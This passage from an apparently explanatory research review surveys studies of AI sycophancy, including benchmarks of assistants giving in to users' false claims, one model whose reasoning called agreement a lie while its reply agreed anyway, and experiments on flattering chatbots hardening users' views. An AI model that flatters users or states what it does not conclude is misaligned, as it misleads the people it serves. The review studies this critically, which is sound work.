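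The researchers scored polarisation from the spread of opinions, with 0 meaning that everyone agreed. The score started close to 1 and fell to 0.45 in the human-only grid, to 0.36 on average in the AI-only grids and to 0.20 in the mixed grid, where statements answering "no" had disappeared.

This is weak evidence that AI brings people together, because Gaubert and colleagues ran the human-only and mixed grids only once each. They ran the AI-only version 21 times, and the confidence interval they report implies a standard deviation across runs of about 0.3, which is more than the difference between the human-only and mixed grids. The instructions also asked for a consensus. When the researchers told the models to give their own opinion instead, polarisation ended at 0.57. And a low polarisation score doesn't show whose view prevailed, because a grid in which everyone has adopted the model's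 default view can score the same as one in which everyone has compromised.

### One person among models

If only one participant in a chain is human, that person's position affects how much of their contribution survives. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divided story writing into six stages: a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. Each contributor saw the writing prompt and the output of the previous stage. The 333 people and 607 calls to an AI model produced 427 stories.

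Readers found stories from AI-only chains more creative than those from human-only chains, but the AI-only stories resembled one another more. In mixed chains, people took one role and AI took the rest. People who wrote the plan made the stories more varied without making them less creative, and this variety lasted through all the later AI stages. People who did the revising also made the stories more varied, but made them less creative. People who wrote the draft or the reviews added much less variety.

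Li and colleagues attribute this to AI's tendency to keep and elaborate on what it received, while people more often cut or changed things. This seems to contradict the grid experiment, in which GPT-4o soon abandoned John and his cat. But the grid ran for 25 rounds and asked each participant to add ideas, whereas the writing chain had only six stages with defined tasks. Small additions may leave a plan intact over a short chain but obscure it over a longer one.

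The result suggests that what a user writes first can have a lasting influence if later steps build on it. Building on earlier text could also carry a mistaken premise through a long conversation, but the experiment did not test this because it measured only stories, where no premise is mistaken.

*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a loop in which both sides adapt to each other. A person and the model Llama 3 70B each learned made-up words, such as "watopo" and "pikuku", for coloured shapes. They then played four rounds of a guessing game in which one named a picture and the other tried to pick it out from three others. Both could change the words during the game. The researchers compared 15 of these pairs with 15 pairs of people and with pairs of models from earlier work.

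Pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs all developed words they could use to communicate. In the languages from pairs of models, there was less variety and the same word more often had different meanings. The mixed pairs' languages were closer to the human ones, so the person's prior mostly won here. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was flexible and the people had strong preferences.

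This is the opposite of what happened with the classifier and the faces, but the theory of unequal priors accounts for both results. The classifier never changed its answers, so only the people could change theirs. Llama had no strong prior about what to call three orange circles. Its prompt also contained a word list in which each new label replaced the old one, so the design made its labels easy to change. An assistant with a well-supported default answer about vaccines, and training that discourages it from abandoning that answer, would be more like the classifier.

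### A new learner at every step

In most of these chains, each person takes part once and then leaves, so nothing builds up as it does for a returning user. The flu shot example settled at 59 without that buildup and at 90 with it, and a chain of new people can only measure something like the 59.

There are three partial exceptions. Lewandowsky and colleagues had each person respond to their own earlier answers, but they mixed eight topics together, and the numbers they fed back gave participants no reason to change their beliefs about how long people live. Glickman and Sharot followed the same people over hundreds of trials, but the algorithms never responded to them. The pairs who invented a language responded to each other, but for about an hour and on a subject nobody had an opinion about beforehand.

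A chain also passes on only what people write or choose. If someone repeats a statement about red meat in the same words but with twice the conviction, neither the next participant nor the researcher sees a difference.

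## Tests of how far assistants move toward the user

Researchers can measure accommodation without users. They ask an assistant a question, ask it again with an opinion, a conversation or a stored profile added, and compare the replies. In the linear model, the user drifts toward the default view if the result is below 1 and away from it if the result is above 1.

### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants. When the researchers challenged correct replies with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To look for the cause, they analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices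 from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by about six percentage points at most. The raters also favoured truthful replies.

This analysis doesn't show whether the raters liked agreement when the user was wrong or mainly when she was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the two cases by grading 41,783 examples from three sets of human ratings. In the Anthropic data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

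For valid factual claims, where agreement is appropriate, the gaps were 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, they were 3.4, 23.4 and minus 2.3 points. So on these invalid claims, Chatbot Arena's voters rewarded flattery, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred responses that challenged the user. Training on votes like Chatbot Arena's is more likely to produce a sycophantic model.

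### What training does with the reward

Strong training can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average. Shapira and colleagues proved that average scores determine whether agreement rises or falls under weak training pressure, but a few very high-scoring replies can matter more under strong pressure. For example, if every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, and the tenth scores 3, a model that initially agrees 30% of the time would agree 26% of the time after light training and 71% of the time under four times the pressure.

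Real training can also increase or decrease sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms increased and others decreased.

Developers can also replace human raters with an AI judge that follows written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues screened 3,602 values for ones likely to make such a judge favour sycophancy, and picked 20, including supportiveness and social harmony. They then asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

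The researchers trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on criteria that emphasised either one of these values or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained on the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for copies trained on the opposites and 37.9% for copies trained with a neutral judge. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps and was still widening at the end. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Well-meant criteria can therefore make a model more sycophantic, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens to developers who aren't looking for it.

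### When the user states an opinion

The measure closest to accommodation is in *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026). Language models wrote 32 messages about each of 349 factual claims, such as one about how much daily social media use raises teenagers' anxiety. The messages range from sceptical to convinced and give no new evidence. Two AI judges estimate the probability that each message implies for the claim, and likewise for each reply. The score is the slope of the reply's log-odds on the message's log-odds, multiplied by 100. In the linear model this slope is the accommodation c, so a score of 20 means c is 0.2.

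Among the flagship models of August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1, which is indistinguishable from zero. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 both scored 7. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 14, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28. All of these scores are far below 100, but their exact values are uncertain because two models wrote the test messages, and every model tested scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's messages than on the other's.

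If these values held throughout a series of chats, the user's view would converge on the model's default view. With a susceptibility of 0.1, the gap between the two would halve in about 7 exchanges with Claude Fable 5 and about 9 with GLM-5.2.

The models accommodated much more when the user gave them a task, such as writing the note to the manager in the flu shot example. The flagships' scores rose to between 17 and 70. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where an accurate answer clearly mattered, so a request for talking points in a school debate wouldn't qualify. In one test, the user asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health claim, and Grok 4.6 kept the exaggerated number while Claude Fable 5 corrected it. At a score of 70, the gap would take about 23 exchanges to halve, so a user who mostly assigns tasks may see little of the default view.

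### When the user keeps pushing

The Pander Score uses a single message, but users can push back repeatedly. SYCON Bench (Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests five-turn conversations in which the user follows one of several prepared strategies. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapts two of SYCON Bench's scenarios and extends the conversations to 25 turns.

A language model plays a user who is certain of something false, for example that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight. It reads each reply, brings a new argument every time and never gives in. The assistant "collapses" when it asserts the falsehood as its own view. In the other scenario, the user takes a stereotype for granted while asking for advice. The study covered four commercial models and three small open ones. The commercial models collapsed on these shares of the questions:

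| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | False facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include some questions, between 2% and 8%, that the model didn't answer correctly in the first place. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, and a human annotator agreed with 88% of its verdicts.

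The totals would rise with every turn even if repeated pressure didn't weaken the models' resistance, because each turn is another chance to give in. Of the false facts that Claude Sonnet 5 was still resisting after turn 5, it accepted 34% by turn 10. Of those it was still resisting after turn 15, it accepted only 7% by turn 20. This is the pattern to expect if a model's priors are stronger on some questions than on others and it gives up its weakest answers first.

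The simulated user has a susceptibility of zero, so these results describe the most stubborn users. A real person might accept the correction by the third reply, but if she doesn't, the assistant often ends up agreeing with her. Each test also stops at the first collapse, so it doesn't show whether the assistant would return to the right answer a turn later.

Two other studies also found more sycophancy when conversations went beyond a single message. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 390 scenarios designed to elicit sycophancy, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that all three models it tested changed more correct answers when the user stated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once.

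It is unclear whether a model that gives in has changed its conclusion or is only telling the user what she wants to hear. DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted the story about the traffic lights at turn 12. In its written reasoning, it described agreeing as a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed cases where the model gave in. But *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that work with images as well as text, found that when the answer became sycophantic, the reasoning usually did too. Under repeated pressure, the rates of sycophancy in reasoning and in answers differed by less than one percentage point on average.

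### When the assistant has a history with the user

An assistant can also learn about a user from earlier conversations. Jain and colleagues had 38 students ask a chatbot their ordinary questions for two weeks, about 90 each. They then gave these histories to five models and asked the models for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, so a reply that found no fault with the user counted as agreement sycophancy.

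Without any history, the assistants found no fault 30% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. A short profile based on the student's history raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full histories raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the student. Even unrelated conversations with no information about the student added 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

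GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either histories or profiles. Llama 4 Scout also showed no significant change with profiles, but the full histories added 25 points.

Perspective sycophancy followed a different pattern. The students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views, without knowing which explanations drew on their history. Giving the two tested models the history made no significant difference by itself, but the ratings rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the model could guess the student's politics very accurately. Unlike telling a user she was right in a quarrel, explaining a tax proposal from her side requires the assistant to work out her politics first.

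Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages written for invented users. Putting that user's profile directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and coding slightly reduced agreement. When such a conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile added only 3.9 points.

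How open the user seemed to disagreement mattered more than her profile. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. People with firm priors already have an advantage in mixed chains, and they gain a second one here because the assistant also defers to them more.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report far higher figures in *PersistBench*. They gave 18 models memories about a user and an objective question that the user's beliefs should not have influenced. The median failure rate was about 97%, and the lowest was 59%, for GPT-5.2. Much of the difference arises because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a question as failed if any of three replies failed. If replies to the same question vary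 independently, GPT-5.2 could have failed in as few as 26% of individual replies. The benchmark is good at finding weaknesses, but we can infer little from its rates about how often ordinary users would encounter them.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that memory had a similar effect on how assistants responded to users' factual errors. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting these errors fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with four different memory systems. Across the benchmark's tasks, models gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length.

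### How far the assistant should move

An assistant should sometimes move toward the user, as in the case of the allergic reaction, so a test of sycophancy needs a standard for how far. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) derive one from the model's own probabilities. They ask the model for four numbers: its prior for a claim, the probability of a piece of evidence if the claim is true, the probability of that evidence if the claim is false, and its posterior after seeing the evidence. The model's error is the difference between its stated posterior and the one Bayes' rule gives from the first three numbers.

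They then ask for the posterior again, once with a named third person who believes the claim and once with the user believing it. The third person is a control, because anybody's opinion may carry some information. In the earlier vaccine example, one worrying report should raise a 20% prior to 27%. If a model's estimate is 27% after the report alone, 30% when the third person is worried and 40% when the user is, then the odds are about 1.6 times as high with the user's worry as with the third person's, and that extra factor is the sycophantic part.

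This factor was about 3.2 for the very small Llama 3.2 1B and 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the tests, which covered predicting how conversations end and judging morality and cultural norms. For GPT-4o mini, the stranger's opinion multiplied the odds by about 1.4, and the user's multiplied them by only a further 1.08. A test without the stranger would have counted nearly all of that movement as sycophancy.

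Sycophancy can also bring a model closer to the Bayesian answer. When the model had updated too little on the evidence, the user's opinion sometimes pushed it the rest of the way. Atwell and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reason, since a user with the opposite opinion would have pushed the model further from that answer.

The standard checks only whether a model's probabilities fit together, so a model with an absurd prior can pass. The calculated posterior also leaves out people's opinions, even when they are evidence, such as a doctor's opinion about a symptom. The probabilities a model states on request may differ from the confidence its ordinary replies convey, so Botas and colleagues score the replies instead.

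In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added a suggested answer to exam questions and attributed it either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. On half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so the model would have improved its answer by switching. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's suggestions and 98% of the trustworthy source's. Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% of the user's, but also only 27% of the source's.

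Opus 5 hardly distinguished between a bare opinion and a textbook. A test that used only the user's mistaken suggestions would have missed this and made Opus 5 look much better than Sonnet 5. In the theory's terms, the weight both models give new information depends too little on its quality, which would make Sonnet 5 easy to mislead and Opus 5 hard to correct.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad doubt that a wish for approval explains much of this. When they told the models that only a private grader would see the answer, the user's false claim still influenced the models about as much. When they disabled a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. This seems to conflict with the DeepSeek reasoning that described agreement as a lie. Both could be right, because a model may take a single suggestion as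 information but give in to the twelfth repetition to please the user.

### Default views on contested questions

If accommodation is usually well below 1, the default view matters a lot. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations the same political questions twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. The configurations were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and two settings of Claude Opus 5. Each run used a new temporary chat with no information about the user's opinion. The chatbots scored 40 actions by American presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country.

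All five put the administrations in the same order. The average score was +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for Trump's in his first term and −2.95 for Trump's in his second. When two different configurations scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs only about 4% of the time. A user who checks one assistant's political judgement against another's will therefore usually get the same view from both. This agreement doesn't establish that the scores are right, because the models may have learned from similar texts and Claude Opus 5 helped to choose the actions.

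The judgements were also fairly stable. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.3 to 0.4 points for the Claude models and Gemini. Runs 25 days apart differed by 0.5 to 0.6 points, which is less than the 0.7 to 0.9 points between most pairs of models on the same day. Listing the actions in a new order each day probably caused part of the difference between days.

Changes made by the companies caused the larger shifts. Mistral changed its system mid-month, and its scores shifted and did not shift back. Claude Sonnet 5's stated knowledge cutoff was later on six days, and its scores changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 was markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The chat interfaces gave users little or no sign of these changes.

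Vasilyev cites a study in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered political questions every week for 36 weeks. It found that their answers drifted slightly to the right, often when new versions were released. Most earlier studies used questionnaires and found views left of centre. But models' positions change when they can answer freely instead of picking an option, and their general positions don't predict how they would vote in specific referendums. "The default view" is therefore better defined for a particular question, asked in a particular way, than for politics as a whole.

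### Whether newer models accommodate less

The best models have become less influenced by a user's stated opinion. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that a user who suggested a wrong answer, while saying she wasn't sure, could reduce Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. By August 2026, several flagship models barely reacted to the user's opinion in conversation. OpenAI's models have also become less sensitive to stored information. GPT-4o failed 88% of the sycophancy questions in *PersistBench*, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2.

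Other developers' models don't show the same improvement. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 failed all the *PersistBench* questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave in on nearly every false fact within 25 turns. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that the effect of model size depends on the setting, and that sycophancy increases with size in some studies.

A model can also score lower on sycophancy because it disagrees too readily. Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy rate of the eight models in *FIGS*, but it failed 26.4% of the scenarios where the user deserved some validation, while none of the other seven failed more than 5.5%. On the Pander Score, Grok 4.6 accommodated the user more than most flagship models did.

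## Controlled experiments on how far users' opinions move

The simulated users in tests of models never change their minds, so those tests can't measure how susceptible users are to influence. To measure that, researchers ask people for their views, let them talk to an assistant, and then ask again. Jiang and colleagues also asked the assistant for its view, so their experiment covers the influence of users on the assistant as well as the assistant's influence on users.

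### Who closes the gap

The 266 participants were American adults recruited online. Each got one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, and a third read a fixed statement against their own view and could search the web. After each debate, the researchers gave the model the conversation and asked how far it agreed with the proposal. These were the average changes, in points on a five-point scale:

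| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | none |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with personal details | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Neither group of chatbot users changed their opinions significantly more than the people who read a statement. The gap between the person's opinion and the model's shrank from 3.5 points to 1.7 with the standard chatbot, and by slightly more with the personalised one. When the gap shrank, the model moved more than the person in 62% of cases with the standard chatbot and 64% with the personalised one.

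In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the gap between people's opinions and the standard chatbot's shrank by 1.75 points. The chatbot's own movement can account for at most 1.19 of those points, so people moved at least 0.56 points toward it on average, or 16% of the original distance. With the personalised chatbot, the minimum is 12%. The researchers conclude that people's opinions barely shifted, but that is true only in comparison with the fixed statement. Some of the movement toward the chatbots would have happened without any persuasion, because people who first answer near the end of a scale tend to answer more moderately the second time, and in this experiment a more moderate answer was also closer to the chatbot's.

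The debate may also have had a modest effect of its own that the experiment was too small to detect. Opinions changed by 0.12 points more with the standard chatbot than with the statement, with a confidence interval from about −0.22 to 0.46. The averages ignore direction, so they include random changes both toward the chatbot and away from it. The three groups reported in the paper add up to 249 people, not the stated 259, which is another reason not to read much into small differences between them.

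The model's movement is harder to interpret than the people's because GPT-4o was giving up an opposing position the researchers had assigned to it, not a view it had acquired in training. On some topics, the participant's view was probably closer to the model's default than the assigned position was, so returning to that default would look the same as giving in to the user. The experiment shows that the effect of an instruction to hold a position weakens during a conversation, but it didn't measure how firmly GPT-4o would have defended its own recommendation.

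The model changed its position after 40% of messages containing a personal story and 41% of messages containing a logical argument. One participant described how a school's community service requirement had led her to love volunteering, and the model moved toward supporting such requirements, even though a single story is weak evidence about a policy for every school.

Participants noticed that the chatbot had moved toward their position, but they underestimated how far. Someone who doesn't notice a concession may mistake the chatbot's final position for an independent opinion. Both sides became less likely to change position as the debate went on, so most of the adjustment happened early.

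### More certain, but no closer to the answer

Batista and Griffiths tested their proof's prediction on 557 people using the 2-4-6 puzzle, in which the true rule is "all even numbers". Participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. GPT-5.1 then supplied two more sequences, one at a time, and participants guessed and rated again after each one. The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes.

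| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants found the rule about as rarely with the uninstructed assistant as with the one told to confirm their guesses. With a fifth version, told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, 11.8% found it. Flattery therefore did no extra harm here, presumably because the default assistant was already choosing examples that fitted people's guesses.

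Most people who saw random sequences didn't find the rule either, but they stopped believing their wrong guesses. Their confidence fell by more than half the scale, which was an improvement because the guesses were wrong. Random sequences also worked better than sequences chosen to contradict the guess, possibly because an example such as 2-8-14 refutes "going up by two" but still suggests that the numbers must rise in equal steps. An assistant that always argues against the user is still choosing its evidence in response to her, and she may learn less from it than from one that ignores her guess.

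Dropout may have raised the success rate in the group shown random sequences, where 16% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group whose guesses were confirmed. But even if all the missing people had failed to find the rule, the success rate would still have been around 25%, well above the other groups.

A bigger limitation is that the puzzle suits the theory very well, because the assistant can support a typical wrong guess with correct examples. People encounter more evidence against their real beliefs. For example, someone who thinks the flu shot gives people the flu can meet a healthy vaccinated neighbour the next day. On the other hand, nobody in the experiment cared whether the rule was about even numbers, and people may be less willing to give up a belief they care about.

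### Political attitudes and personal quarrels

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, on beliefs that people care about. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. The chatbot had instructions to validate their view or to question it, or had no instructions. A control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

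The validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning one had the opposite effect. People considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the questioning one highly biased. Talking to the validating chatbot also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy relative to the average person's.

The group whose chatbot had no instructions is the most relevant to everyday use, though. John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot can amplify political views when told to be agreeable, but they don't show that ordinary assistants were doing so in 2025.

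People who ask for advice about a quarrel often hope to hear that they were right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns.

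Participants who got sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. The 25% corresponds to a rating of roughly 5.2 instead of 4.2 on a seven-point scale, a large difference after one conversation about a real conflict. Neither the reply's tone (warm or machine-like) nor whether participants thought a person had written it made a significant difference to these judgements.

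However, the experiment compared the sycophantic AI with one that didn't take the participant's side, and no group went without AI. If people would have rated themselves at 4.7 on their own, the sycophantic AI raised the rating by half a point and the other AI lowered it by half a point. If they would have said 5.2 on their own, the sycophantic AI changed nothing and the other AI lowered the rating by a full point. The experiment shows that the choice of assistant matters, but not whether the sycophantic one moved people away from where they began.

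In the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues also report that the sycophantic replies less often mentioned the other person in the conflict and less often considered that person's perspective. Someone in a conflict with her sister might become surer that she was right without reading anything false, because the reply left out her sister's side of the story.

### Decisions that moved closer together

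In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a sycophantic assistant made people's choices less polarised. The 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest some money, and how much tax an imaginary person owed. For each decision, a participant first said which way she was leaning. She then either decided immediately or chatted for two and a half to four minutes before deciding, with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, which had been given her leaning.

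Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. After a chat with the ordinary version, the gap was about a fifth smaller, with both groups moving by roughly the same amount. The estimated gap shrank for 25 of the 30 decisions. Among the other five, only the decision about how much to pay for two bags of coffee came close to a statistically significant increase in the gap.

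The chatbot was sycophantic in that 62% of the points it raised supported the participant's leaning. But the other 38% may have been more useful to the participant. Someone who leans toward sending the stranger a lot of money has probably already thought of reasons to be generous, but may not have considered that the money could get lost on the way. On questions with a right answer, participants' errors shrank after the chat, which suggests they learned something.

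A second version, told to make participants confident in their leaning, raised supporting points 77% of the time and left the two sides about as far apart as they were without a chat. If the trend from 62% to 77% continued, a chatbot would start pushing people apart at around 80%. That is a rough extrapolation from two averages, but Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar trend across individual tasks. In terms of the linear model, the ordinary chatbot behaved as if its accommodation were below 1, and the more sycophantic one as if it were about 1.

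People became more confident in their decisions after chatting with the ordinary version. Their confidence rose more after chatting with the more sycophantic version, even though that version reduced their errors less. Some of the added confidence was therefore unearned, as in the number puzzle.

Choices can also move closer together without getting better. On questions of taste or morality, both groups may have moved toward the chatbot's default view. If GPT-5.2 tends to favour sending the stranger half, generous and selfish participants would become more alike after talking to it, and the measure of polarisation would fall. The analysis measures the distance between the groups but doesn't show whose view they were approaching.

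### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the comparison groups. People who talk to an agreeable chatbot can end up more extreme than people who talk to a challenging one (the comparison Cheng and colleagues made) and still be no more extreme than people who talk to nobody (the comparison Conlon and Schwardmann made). Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems did at the time, so their results may be better evidence of what a blunter assistant would change than of what ordinary assistants add.

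Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed in agreeableness. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy above agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. They gave each of 200 people one version and had them discuss stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions, the accurate version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the one without special instructions 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%.

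Despite these large differences between the models, people changed their ratings in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they talked to. But the direction of the changes may have differed. About three quarters of the people who changed their rating after talking to the ordinary version moved further from the neutral midpoint, compared with about half of those who talked to the accurate version. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accurate version and 4% with the ordinary one. The most sycophantic version was no worse than the ordinary one on either measure.

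This is weak evidence that ordinary assistants may harden opinions a little and that a less agreeable one would do so less. Each version had only about 50 users, Naveed and Fain report the hardening figures without a statistical test, and the overall difference in falling confidence narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The study also had no group without AI, so some people may have hardened their views just by thinking about the topic for a few minutes.

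Another difference is how much the participants already knew. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had read about each decision only minutes earlier, so their leanings were weak and a few good points could change them. Americans have already heard most of the arguments about gun control. In a quarrel, the assistant usually has only the user's account. It can suggest how the user's sister might see things, but it can't report what she would have said. An assistant with less independent information has less to offset its agreement with the user.

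The content of the replies also seems to matter more than their tone. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, some chatbots gave one-sided facts and others only validated people or disagreed with them. The one-sided facts caused most of the increase in extremity and certainty, while the validation made the conversation more enjoyable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. A developer who removed the compliments but kept the one-sided facts would make the assistant less pleasant without reducing its influence much.

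Conversation length explains little of the disagreement, because nearly all the conversations were short. Naveed and Fain's discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges. In tests with simulated users, many models that kept their position for five turns had abandoned it by the twenty-fifth, so experiments this short may observe assistants when they are most independent of the user.

### What people prefer

People's ratings of an assistant can feed back into its training, so participants' preferences in these experiments also bear on how later models behave. Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones, and Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and trusted the AI more. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

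These results are compatible if people like about as much agreement as ordinary assistants already provide, which is the pattern Naveed and Fain found. Their participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions higher than the ordinary one. Training on such ratings would discourage developers from making assistants blunter, but it wouldn't necessarily keep making assistants more sycophantic. Participants may also have rated the accurate version lower because of how it phrased its disagreement, since the researchers didn't vary tone and agreement separately.

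### When the assistant has a view of its own

In most of these experiments, the chatbot's position depended on the participant's. To find out whether people drift toward a model's default view, researchers need a chatbot that takes the same position with every participant.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues gave people writing about an issue an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Those people became more likely to adopt that side themselves, even without arguing with the assistant. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence has to fit the rest of her paragraph around it, and she may persuade herself in the process.

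*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) comes closer to separating the default view from the assistant's agreeableness. In its experiment, participants got AI search results about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. The results were biased either for or against the system, in either a neutral or a very sycophantic tone. The bias strongly affected participants' attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller effect. The researchers chose ranked-choice voting because it is less well known, which probably made attitudes easier to shift than attitudes on abortion would be.

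Research on persuasion also suggests that a model doesn't need to know much about someone to influence her. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these studies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring political arguments to a person's demographics or initial attitudes had a small effect compared with the effects of the model's size, its training or the rhetorical strategy it was told to use. But Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to people's personality or politics were more influential than generic ones. A strong generic argument may still reach far more people, because it works on users the assistant knows nothing about.

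In another experiment that Akbulut and colleagues describe, people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. This gives users some protection against a foolish default view, but less against a mistaken one supported by plausible arguments.

People often distrust an assistant that disagrees with them, but it can still influence them. Song and colleagues had 83 people prepare for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that opposed their views, supported them or took a balanced approach. Those with the opposing chatbot trusted it less but changed their opinions more than the others did. Rathje and colleagues' participants likewise considered the questioning chatbot highly biased but became less certain after talking to it.

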